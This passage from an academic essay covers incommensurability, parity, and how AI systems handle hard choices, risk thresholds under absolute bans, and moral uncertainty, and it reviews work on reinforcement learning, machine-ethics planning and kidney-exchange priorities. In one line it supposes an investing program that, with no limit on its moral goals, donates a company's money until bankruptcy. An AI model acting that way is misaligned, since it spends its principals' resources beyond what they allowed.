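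Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argued instead that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, which she calls being *on a par*. Mozart and Michelangelo are creative in such different ways that neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable to him. Chang holds that a small difference of one kind can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

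In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". Similar reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Someone who believes in incomparability will also expect comparability to stop somewhere along the series, so by using her principle, Chang assumes much of what she needs to prove.

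John Broome thinks that most supposed cases of incomparability are cases of vagueness. If we line up legal careers from best to worst and compare each with one fixed career in music, the best are better than the musical career and the worst are worse. Broome argues that for those in between, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. His argument relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that $y$ is better than $x$ and not false that $x$ is better than $y$, then $x$ is better than $y$. Several philosophers have given counterexamples to this principle. A simpler argument for his view is that we already know words like "better" are vague, so we shouldn't add a new relation if vagueness explains the cases.

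These readings call for different answers from a model.

| Reading | Is *fight* better than *stay*? | What a model should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance (Regan) | Yes or no, but we don't know which | Its best estimate |
| Vagueness (Broome) | Neither true nor false | A ranking only if every acceptable way of making "better" precise gives it |
| Incomparability (Raz) | No, and it isn't worse or equal | No ranking |
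| Parity (Chang) | No, but they are comparable | That they are on a par |

A model that must return an act will return *fight* or *stay* on any reading, but the readings differ over how it may choose. Chang claims in *Human in the Loop!* that the relation between the options always permits a coin toss under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never under parity. The claim about uncertainty is too broad, because someone who is 90% sure that one option is better has a reason to choose it. The claim about parity is controversial. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if they are incommensurable.

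### Wang's argument about optimisers

In a 2026 conference paper, Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify incommensurable options because they are optimisers. An optimiser can handle several objectives in two basic ways.

The program can combine the considerations into a single score, as the planner in a self-driving car usually does. But a single score works only if all the options can be ranked against each other. If neither *fight* nor *stay* scores higher, their scores are equal, so *fight+*, the slightly improved version of *fight*, must score higher than *stay*. This contradicts the third premise of the small-improvement argument, that *fight+* is not better than *stay*.

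The other method is Pareto filtering, which keeps every option that no alternative beats on one value while matching it on the rest. Wang gives two examples to show that passing the filter isn't a sign of incommensurability:

- If lives and desserts are separate values, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake both pass, although one is obviously better.
- Three apples and four oranges pass alongside one apple and seven oranges. They pass if the shopper is indifferent between them, and they also pass if she finds them incommensurable.

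Wang is right about both methods, but a program can also store an incomplete ranking directly, with one list of pairs in which the first option is better and another of pairs that are equal. For the student, the first list would contain only "*fight+* is better than *fight*". The builder would also have to mark which of the pairs missing from both lists are incommensurable and which ones nobody has considered yet. Wang might object that the builder, not the program, has then identified the hard choice, but we say that an ordinary program ranks the options even though its builder supplies the weights.

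### What goes wrong if a program can't identify hard choices

One of the three problems Wang describes, the *blockage problem*, is that many moral theories don't assign exact weights to values. Even if every ethicist agreed that several weightings of efficiency and fairness were acceptable, a program with one fixed weighting couldn't represent that agreement. This is the most serious of the three problems because it would remain even if all moral uncertainty and disagreement disappeared. Utilitarianism and theories with strict lexical priorities avoid it.

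The *untrustworthiness problem* is that we would distrust a student who found Sartre's case easy, and so may also distrust a machine that finds every case easy. This problem seems weaker because, as Wang himself points out, people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to find any of them hard.

The *unreliability problem* affects programs that learn values from people's choices. If someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona, she may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking further. Wang argues that her behaviour can't show which of these happened. That is true of a single choice, but a series of choices could provide some evidence. A small discount on Barcelona should lead her to choose it if she is indifferent, but may not if the cities are incommensurable for her. She might also ignore the discount because she is uncertain, so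 even a series of choices wouldn't fully settle the question.

A large language model can generate text that calls a choice hard and explains why. Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice, because he thinks the model is predicting text rather than weighing objectives of its own. He accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which options people find incommensurable, but doubts that this is practical, since few people distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Accurate predictions would be enough, though, if the aim is only to return the right verdict on a described case.

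### Using several weightings at once

Wang proposes an ensemble of scoring functions that assign slightly different weights to the same values. The program ranks one option above another only if every function scores it higher. This approach builds on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one.

Suppose the student's options have the following scores, and any weight on the war from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, with the remaining weight on his mother. Each option's total changes linearly with the weight, so we only need to check the two ends of the range.

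| Option | War | Mother | Total, weight 0.4 | Total, weight 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Fight* | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| *Fight+* | 8.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| *Stay* | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The weightings give different rankings of *fight* and *stay*, and still do when *fight+* replaces *fight*, but all of them rank *fight+* above *fight*. The ensemble therefore satisfies all the premises of the small-improvement argument. A large enough improvement does settle the choice, since fighting ranks above staying under every weighting once its war score exceeds 11.

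Replacing the ensemble with a single range of values for each option would lose information needed to rank them. Joshua Gert proposed that one option is better than another if its lowest value is above the other's highest. The ranges for *fight* and *fight+* overlap (4.4 to 5.6 and 4.6 to 5.9), so this rule doesn't rank *fight+* above *fight*. No other rule for comparing ranges would work with these numbers either, because *fight+* is better than *fight* but not better than *stay*, and *fight* and *stay* have exactly the same range. Any rule that ranks *fight+* above one must also rank it above the other. The ensemble avoids this because it keeps track of which weighting produced each total. More generally, Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, shows that under certain reasonable assumptions only one rule for comparing ranges leaves room for parity, and she argues that even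 that rule has an implication we might reject.

Wang's ensemble is closer to ordinary optimisation than his argument suggests. Suppose one option beats another if no weighting in the ensemble ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. An ensemble with a single weighting is then just a weighted sum, and one with every weight from 0 to 1 gives the same results as the Pareto filter. The interesting cases are intermediate ranges of weights that leave some choices open but still rank saving millions of lives above a piece of cake.

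The builder still has to choose the range, because most theories don't specify its limits. Widening it from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8 would make more options incommensurable. A range is usually easier to defend than an exact weight, but its limits are still exact, which someone who believes in vagueness will find implausible.

The same table could describe a student who believes that one weighting is correct but doesn't know which. Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, an engineering method for dealing with uncertain weights, because his method assumes that no single weighting is correct. The table doesn't show which assumption is true. The ensemble therefore detects incommensurability only if the builder has already decided that all its weightings are permissible.

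### Could a machine resolve a hard choice?

Wang's other main claim is that an optimiser that identified a hard choice still couldn't *resolve* it. Resolving a choice, in his sense, means going from having no preference to having one by deliberating, without learning new facts. If Sartre's student decides after much thought that he is someone who puts his country first, he has changed his priorities and so changed himself. A coin toss would also have produced an answer, but without changing his priorities.

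Wang takes it as a fact that no AI agent can change its objectives as people do. Some programs revise their own reward functions, but they do this under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes. This reasonably describes current systems, but it makes the difference one of autonomy, not optimisation. A builder could write a rule that shifts the weights whenever the ensemble disagrees, and the program would then have a ranking. Wang would object that the change belongs to the builder. He accepts that people's ways of revising their priorities also come partly from their upbringing, but he thinks these don't normally serve somebody else's purposes.

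It's also unclear whether we should want machines to resolve hard choices. Wang notes that a machine free to change its priorities might adopt dangerous ones, and that some trade-offs may be for people to make. But he also suggests that if machines should ever be accountable for hard choices, they would have to resolve them rather than select at random, because random selection partly breaks the link between the agent and the choice.

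### Goodman and Chang on machines

Goodman reached a similar conclusion earlier with a shorter argument. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything that matters to one number. Options that are on a par can't be represented that way, so AI can't resolve hard choices. He adds that AI shouldn't resolve them either, because people commit themselves to a view of what matters when they make a hard choice, and they shouldn't delegate that commitment.

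Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job candidates and has to treat men and women fairly. One standard of fairness requires its estimates to be equally accurate for both groups, so among candidates with an estimated 70% chance of being suitable, 70% of the women and 70% of the men should be. A second standard requires suitable men and women to receive the same average score, and a third requires the same for unsuitable men and women. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a program generally can't satisfy all of these standards at once. Goodman infers that the standards are on a par. But the proof shows only that a builder generally has to give up at least one standard, and one could still be better than the others. To establish parity, he would also need to show that slightly improving one of them wouldn't make it the best.

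Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, argues that AI designers make three mistakes about values. They measure values in units, like length or weight, they allow options only to be better or equal, and they assume that we discover values, although we partly create them by choosing. The first criticism is too general, because a rule such as lexical priority needs only the order of the options on each value. The third is the basis of her view of hard choices. When the existing reasons don't settle a choice, she thinks people can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. In her example, as reported in the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Harry was on a par with Tom and Dick, and committing to him makes him the best person to spend your life with.

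Wang has four criticisms of Goodman and Chang:

- They don't examine specific technologies closely enough, and neither discusses large language models. (Goodman wrote before ChatGPT.)
- They don't explain why a machine needs to recognise hard choices when older software never did.
- They apply a theory about responding to reasons to machines that don't respond to reasons.
- They offer no constructive proposal.

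The second criticism is the strongest, and Wang answers it himself with the blockage problem. The third is less persuasive. A machine could flag options that are on a par *for the people affected* without responding to any reasons itself, just as a thermometer can show that someone has a fever. The fourth is unfair to Chang, since Wang himself reports her proposal that a machine should stop at a hard choice and wait for human input.

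### Rules for choosing from an incomplete ranking

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes *optimising*, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from *maximising*, which requires only that no other option is better than the one chosen. If the student's options are incommensurable, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. A program that follows the maximising rule can therefore permit either one.

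Isaac Levi's rule is stricter than the maximising rule and permits an option only if it is best by at least one relevant consideration. The two rules give different results for the clinic in the previous section, which could hide a patient's medicine, send a nurse to persuade him, or accept his refusal. Sending the nurse was second on both harm and autonomy, and no single weighting ranked it first. Suppose that every weight on harm from 0.5 to 0.65 is acceptable. Neither alternative is better than sending the nurse under all of these weights, so the maximising rule permits sending the nurse. Levi's rule excludes it, even if each weighting counts as a separate consideration. Someone who thinks sending the nurse is reasonable has a reason to prefer the maximising rule.

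If several options remain, the program can defer to a person or choose at random. Deferring makes sense if the decision belongs to that person, as the choice about the medicine may belong to the patient, but a car with half a second to react can't wait for an answer. Choosing at random is quick and sometimes fair. In Boot's example, a coin toss between treating the serious cases and treating the milder ones gives all 1,000 patients the same chance of treatment. But a coin toss seems a poor way for the student to decide whether to leave his mother.

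A program that works with incomplete rankings also needs a carefully worded Pareto principle. The usual version states that an outcome is better overall if it is better for one person and *at least as good* for everyone else. Many writers put *not worse* instead, which is equivalent only if the ranking is complete. Brian Hedden shows in *Parity and Pareto* that when the ranking is incomplete, the *not worse* version leads to cycles. Suppose that a career in law is incommensurable with one in music, and remains so if the legal career is slightly improved (law+).

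| Plan | Ann | Ben | Cara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | law+ | music | law |
| 2 | law | law+ | music |
| 3 | music | law | law+ |

Plan 1 beats plan 2 because it is better for Ann and not worse for the others. In the same way, plan 2 beats plan 3 because of Ben, and plan 3 beats plan 1 because of Cara. A programmer could easily cause this cycle by writing "not worse" in the code.

### Can a series of permitted choices leave someone worse off?

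Suppose the student has a place in the Free French forces where he could do slightly more good (*fight+*) than in an ordinary one (*fight*). He gives it up to stay at home (*stay*), then later is offered the ordinary place and takes it. The maximising rule permits both changes because *stay* is incommensurable with both *fight+* and *fight*. But he ends up with *fight* when he could have kept *fight+*. Philosophers compare this to a "money pump", a series of trades that gradually drains someone's money.

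Broome replies that people may change their minds, and that there is a puzzle only if the student doesn't repudiate his earlier decision. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that careers and similar projects succeed only if people stick with them, so the reasons for choosing one are also reasons against constantly switching. These replies work well for the student but less well for a program that allocates hospital beds, which has no projects of its own.

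Chang answers that committing to *stay* creates a new reason for staying, so *stay* and *fight* are no longer on a par. Anders Herlitz objects to all such two-step methods, in which something new decides between the options that the original reasons leave open. They can violate the principle that an option permitted from a larger set remains permitted when other options are removed. He argues that they therefore allow money pumps too, though extra conditions on the second step might prevent this.

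A program can use simple rules to avoid this. One is to keep its current option unless another beats it. The program then never gives up *fight+*, but the result depends on which option came first. Another is to remember the options it has turned down and refuse anything worse than one of them. The program may then move from *fight+* to *stay*, but not from *stay* to *fight*. A program with the same values that had never been offered *fight+* could still move from *stay* to *fight*, so the two programs would be permitted different choices between the same two options.

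## Acting under risk and under uncertainty about moral theory

Most of the rules above take the result of each option as given, but people and machines usually have only probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which.

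Jill can give her patient drug A, which will almost certainly bring relief, or she can choose between B and C, knowing that one is a cure and the other is fatal but not which is which. If she must do what has the best outcome, she should give the cure, which she can't identify. She should pick B or C if the rule is instead to do what is most likely to have the best outcome. Suppose a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000. Drug A then has an expected value of about 8, while B and C each have one of (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 1,000) = −495. Maximising expected value gives the sensible answer, drug A, but this rule has to be added to a theory that only ranks outcomes.

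### How much risk an absolute ban allows

Theories with absolute bans have more trouble with probabilities. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, however much good it would do, and that an act has a probability $p$ of doing so. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers:

- The ban applies whenever $p > 0$. Nearly every act has some tiny chance of killing someone, so this forbids almost everything.
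- The ban applies only when $p = 1$. Almost nothing is that certain, so the ban almost never applies.
- The ban applies when $p$ is above some threshold $t$.

If a rule permits an act only when its chance of killing an innocent person is below a fixed threshold, it can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him. You may shoot a skier who intends to kill, but not an innocent one, who doesn't know he is about to cause an avalanche. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and each skier independently has a 3% chance of being innocent. The rule permits you to shoot either one. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is $1 - 0.97^2$, or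 about 5.9%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

A limit on permissible risk conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. Changing the limit doesn't remove the conflict, because two risks just below any limit can together exceed it.

One reply is that shooting the first skier uses up most of your 5% risk allowance, so you may no longer shoot the second. Tarsney objects in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a risk could then be wrong for one person and permissible for another just because the first had taken more risks earlier in life. A program that kept a running total of risk would also need a rule for when to reset it.

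Another reply is that the ban protects each person separately, so the limit applies to the risk of wronging each skier. Both shots are then permissible, because each skier's chance of being innocent is still 3%. But the chance of wronging at least one person grows with the number of people. If a court convicts 100 defendants, each with an independent 3% chance of being innocent, there is a 95% chance that it punishes at least one innocent person. Someone who accepts criminal courts may have to accept that risk anyway, but allowing it is odd for a theory that absolutely forbids punishing the innocent.

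Tarsney replies that absolutists should judge only single choices. Shooting both skiers is two choices, so if each is permissible, the pair is too. He says the same if you could shoot them separately but decide to use one bullet for both. But if one bullet through both is the only way to stop them, you face a single choice with a 5.9% risk, which exceeds the limit, so you may not shoot. Whether you may kill both therefore depends on whether you could have killed just one. In a program, the verdict would depend on whether the builder had coded two yes-or-no decisions or a single action called "shoot both".

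Tarsney accepts that this is a serious drawback, but argues that every absolutist must face a similar one. If one person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then presumably a thousand people may each do so. It is then hard to see why one person may not do it a thousand times in her life, or all at once, or by pressing a single button, though she would be about 99.996% likely to kill someone innocent. It is a small step from there to killing exactly ten innocent people for certain, and another to killing them when she knows their names. Tarsney would draw the line where a thousand choices become one. If the ban instead protects each person separately, it applies only once she knows the names, because until then each person's risk is still 1%. Tarsney finds that extremely implausible, since it lets people kill as long as they avoid finding out who will die.

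### Where a threshold could come from

Permitting a 27% risk but forbidding a 28% one also seems arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option is hard to defend under almost any attitude to risk.

In Tarsney's example, you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Let $p$ be the probability that you promised. He represents breaking an absolute duty as infinitely bad and fulfilling one as infinitely good.

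| | You promised ($p$) | You didn't ($1-p$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paint the house | $+\infty$ | 5 |
| Go to the game | $-\infty$ | 20 |

Painting reaches 20 or more with probability $p$, and the game does so with probability $1-p$. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every other level. So painting dominates if and only if $p$ is at least 0.5, in which case you should paint.

The argument relies on treating a kept promise as infinitely good. If keeping a promise only avoids a wrong, and so is worth 5 whether or not you promised, painting can never reach 20 and doesn't dominate for any $p$ below 1. A ban on killing seems closer to this case, since we don't normally think people achieve something infinitely good each time they don't kill someone. Tarsney reports that he can drop the assumption of infinite goodness if the agent is also uncertain about a background value that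 affects all her options.

A threshold of 0.5 is also very lax for serious wrongs. It would let a judge punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent, so Tarsney presents it as a minimum requirement that other principles might strengthen. It permits shooting both skiers when the risk is 3% each, but the original problem returns at 30% each, because the combined risk is then 51%.

### Weighing the risk instead

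Lee-Stronach argues in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the problem affects any theory that forbids an act because of the act's own risks, without comparing it with the alternatives. Such theories also fail when every option is risky. If one option has a 10% chance of killing an innocent person and the other has a 40% chance, a 5% limit on that risk forbids both, though the first is plainly less wrong.

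He offers two rules that avoid this. One is to minimise expected wrongdoing first and consider benefits only to break ties. This rule always permits at least one option, but it forbids an act with a 3% risk of wrongdoing if any alternative has a 2.9% risk, however large the benefits. In practice, it is nearly as demanding as a ban on all risk.

The other rule maximises expected value but caps the value of doing good by doing wrong. Suppose that killing an innocent person counts as −1 and that $n$ rescues of ten people count as $0.8n/(n+1)$, which never reaches 0.8. An act certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible. Shooting one skier gains 0.4 for an expected loss of 0.03, and shooting the second gains another 0.13 for the same loss, so the rule permits both. If there were five skiers, shooting the fifth would add only 0.027, which is less than the expected loss, so the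 rule would forbid it.

Lee-Stronach justifies the ceiling by arguing that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. That may explain why a rescue counts for less if it involves killing. But it doesn't explain why the fifth group of ten people should count for less than the first.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar thinks deontologists can adopt two parts of ordinary decision theory. They can rank the reasons for and against an act by strength, and weight each reason by its probability. If killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 100 people die, a 3% risk of doing so counts as three deaths, so saving ten people justifies it. Shooting both skiers counts as six deaths and saves twenty people, so it is justified too. The verdicts on the single shots agree with the verdict on the pair because there is no threshold to cross.

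Lazar also argues that thresholds make verdicts depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose a firefighter may ignore any possibility that is less than 1% likely when deciding whether to start a controlled burn. She can divide "the weather gets worse" into many precise changes of wind and temperature until each falls below 1%, and then ignore them all. Barrington (2022) likewise argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even very remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally.

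Lazar's approach has the same drawback as a large penalty for killing, since saving 101 people would justify an act certain to kill one. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Lazar's version still keeps some of it. An agent can have a stronger reason not to kill than to prevent killings by others, and *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017) adapts the theory so that people needn't always make the sacrifice that would be morally best. Lazar notes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that few deontologists are still strict absolutists, but many think we should save one life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. This view also involves a lexical priority, so Huemer's problem applies to them too.

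### Uncertainty about which theory is correct

In another version of Tarsney's example, you remember exactly what you said to Petunia, but you were on strong painkillers when you promised to paint her house, and you are unsure whether such a promise binds you. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*.

The most direct approach treats moral theories like possible states of the world. Let $C_i$ be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in theory $i$, and let $W_i(x)$ be the choiceworthiness of option $x$, the value that theory $i$ assigns to it. The agent maximises *expected choiceworthiness*, $\sum_i C_i W_i(x)$.

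Suppose you have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that gives option A a value of 10 and option B a value of 0, and a credence of 0.4 in a theory that gives A 0 and B $10k$, where $k$ converts the second theory's units into the first's. Weighted by credence, A scores 6 and B scores $4k$, so B scores higher only if $k$ is greater than 1.5. Neither theory determines $k$, because each defines only how its own values compare with one another. Choosing $k$ raises the same difficulty as comparing Ann's welfare with Ben's, except that there is no obvious fact about theories that could correspond to how much Ann and Ben each have at stake.

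An absolute theory can determine the result of the calculation even if you have little credence in it. If you have a credence of 0.01 in a theory that makes lying infinitely bad, every lie has an expected choiceworthiness of $-\infty$, whatever the other theories imply.

Several methods avoid choosing $k$ directly. The table applies them to A and B, then adds a compromise C that scores 7 on the first theory and $7k$ on the second.

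| Rule | A or B | A, B or C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | B if $k > 1.5$, A if it is lower | C if $k$ is between about 0.64 and 3.5 |
| Follow the theory with the highest credence | A | A |
| Credence-weighted vote for each theory's favourite | A | A |
| Normalise each theory by its variance | A | C |
| Bargain | A with a probability of 0.6, otherwise B | C |

*Following the favoured theory* ignores how much is at stake. It selects A even if A is a catastrophe according to the second theory and the choice hardly matters according to the first. The result also depends on how one counts theories. If the first theory comes in two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, the second becomes the favourite and B is selected, though both versions of the first still recommend A.

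*Voting* avoids that problem if both versions vote for A. But if theories vote only for their favourites, C gets no votes.

*Variance normalisation* subtracts each theory's average score for the options and divides by the standard deviation, which removes $k$. With only two options, every theory that isn't indifferent gives one of them +1 and the other −1, so the method chooses the option favoured by theories with more total credence. With three options, the normalised scores can reflect that C is nearly as good as A on the first theory. But the method also amplifies a theory on which very little is ever at stake, and that theory's supporters might not want this.

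*Bargaining* treats the choice as a negotiation between the theories. A standard version calculates each theory's gain over what it would get without an agreement, raises that gain to the power of the credence in the theory, and maximises the product. If both theories would get 0 without an agreement and $q$ is the probability of choosing A, the product is $(10q)^{0.6}(10k(1-q))^{0.4}$, which is largest at $q = 0.6$ for any $k$. However, someone has to decide what each theory would get without an agreement. If the first would get 3 instead of 0, the probability of choosing A rises to 0.72.

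### Theories as voters in a learning program

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) presents an early implementation of these ideas. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Philosophers had mostly discussed choices between complete options, but such a program takes many small steps. It therefore has to evaluate each step, under each theory, by what will follow if it continues to act on the compromise between theories.

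Their *Nash voting* gives each theory a budget of votes to cast for or against actions during an episode. The program takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total, and training makes each theory's voting strategic. *Variance voting* instead normalises each theory's values and adds them up, weighted by credence.

They tested both methods on trolley problems in small grid worlds. In one problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing and let it hit $X$ people.

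| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | $-X$ |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never selected the natural compromise of switching. The theory with slightly more credence always got its first choice. Variance voting selected switching when the credences were fairly close. In a simpler trolley problem with one decision, the result of Nash voting also didn't depend on the number of people on the track. The number had some effect when the agent faced two trolleys in a row, because a theory could then save votes for a more important decision.

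Variance voting responds to the stakes even in a single decision because it averages the variance over all the situations the agent might meet. Suppose that switching the trolley makes it hit one person, and that the main track has 3 people on it half the time and 21 the other half. The agent has a credence of 0.45 in utilitarianism and 0.55 in deontology. Under Ecoffet and Lehman's formula, the agent does nothing when there are 3 people and switches when there are 21. The verdict in one case depends on which other cases the agent expects to face.

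Normalising each theory's scores by their variance also makes the agent's choice depend on options that are bad under every theory. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. With the button available, the agent in this example does nothing even when there are 21 people on the track. The button greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian scores, so the difference between 1 death and 21 becomes small after normalisation. Nash voting didn't have this problem in their tests. Deleting an option that is worst under every theory would fix this example, but they don't see how to extend the fix to more complicated cases.

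Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one method over the other. They expect any method to sacrifice some desirable property, because Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting system can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter dictates the result. Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments use hand-picked numbers for each theory, such as −4 for pushing, so the results show how the voting rules behave, but not what a real utilitarian and a real Kantian would agree on.

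### Looking back from each outcome

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids putting theories on a common scale. It represents each theory by specifying what kind of information matters, how to extract it from each step of a plan, how to combine it with probabilities, and which results are preferable. For utilitarianism, the information is a number, and the program computes an expected value. For an absolute ban on theft, the information is either "violated" or "not violated", and any positive probability of theft counts as a violation.

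To choose between plans, they use a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, which asks how a decision would look from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome gives grounds for regret under a theory if two things are true:

- Another plan could have led to an outcome that the theory prefers.
- The theory already preferred that other plan when the agent made the decision.

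The second condition means that bad luck alone isn't grounds for regret. A plan's *non-acceptability* is the probability of such regret, summed over the theories, and the program chooses the plan with the lowest sum. Theories can have different ranks. If the chosen plan is better than an alternative under a higher-ranked theory, that alternative doesn't count against the plan under a lower-ranked one.

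In the main example, Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. A new supply will arrive in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying each hour, so his probability of surviving is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4. Applying the procedure to these figures gives the following scores.

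| Ranking | Wait | Steal | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism above the ban on theft | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Ban on theft above utilitarianism | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| Equal ranks | 0.84 | 1 | Wait |

These scores count at most one objection per theory for each outcome, which fits the verbal definition. The printed formula instead counts every outcome of the other plan that provides an objection. Waiting has three possible histories, so stealing would score 3 in the last two rows. The score would then depend on how finely the modeller divided the outcomes, as with the weather in the firefighter example.

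Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version with 10-minute steps, in which Hal might get caught or leave money for Carla. One theory considered only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. When the theories ranked equally, the program chose to steal the insulin, with a regret score of 0.109. When Carla's welfare ranked first, it chose to wait. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the regret comes from outcomes where Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But when they ranked Hal's welfare first, the score fell to 0 although his expected utility stayed the same, so the regret seems to come from the risk to Carla.

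Adding the ban on theft at equal rank raised the score to 0.237 but didn't stop Hal from stealing. A ban that is absolute within its own theory can still be overridden by other theories if it has no priority over them.

The ban would work even less well for killing. Since any positive probability counts as a violation, a plan with a 3% chance of killing someone and a plan with a 60% chance both violate it. The theory then provides no reason to choose the safer plan. Kolker and colleagues say that a theory in their framework could keep all the probabilities, although the computation required would grow exponentially.

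They leave the choice and ranking of theories to the stakeholders who must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects. Someone also has to set the value of a death and how far ahead the program looks. If the system has a non-moral goal as well, it needs a limit on the resources it may devote to morality before reaching that goal. Without one, a program that invests a company's money might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt.

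The ranking also can't express degrees of belief. A stakeholder who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in the ban on theft has to give utilitarianism complete priority or rank the two equally. With the figures for Hal's two hours, he should steal under the first option and wait under the second.

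## Learning the weights from people's judgements

When a theory supplies no weights, a builder can estimate them from people's judgements about cases. The Andersons' programs learned from ethicists, while other projects survey the public, as Geisslinger did to set the weights for a self-driving car. In the United States' national kidney exchange, a committee decides how much priority different patients get. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to estimate these priorities from surveys instead.

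### From a survey to a transplant plan

They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four attributes of patients that should affect who gets a kidney and four that should not. Eighty said age should count, 53 named aspects of health that people can supposedly control, such as diet and drug use, and 44 named other aspects of health unrelated to kidney disease.

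Another 289 people then chose between patients who differed in these three respects. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes 8 profiles and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28.

To turn these choices into numbers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile $i$ a score $p_i$ such that

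$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Only the ratios between scores matter, so they set the highest at 1. (The last column comes up below.)

| Patient | Score fitted directly | Score built from attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.089 |
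| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The matching program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks, from the plans that achieve that number, the one whose recipients have the highest total score. Suppose pair B could swap with either pair A or pair C. If the recipient in A were 70 and the recipient in C were 30, and they were otherwise alike, the program would always choose C.

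Freedman and colleagues use the scores only to break ties because nobody in the survey compared different numbers of patients. The top profile scores 1.000 and the second scores 0.236, which means that about 81% of choices between them should favour the top one, but not that saving the first patient is four times as important. If the program maximised the total score instead, it would save one patient with the top profile rather than four with the second, whose scores add up to 0.945.

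The same problem can arise between plans of equal size. Suppose one plan treats a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, while another treats two patients with the second-ranked profile. The first plan has the higher total under the fitted scores, 1.003 to 0.473. If the scores are instead evenly spaced in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the second plan has the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. Freedman and colleagues tried both sets of scores in simulations and found little difference, so such conflicts were probably uncommon in their simulated pool.

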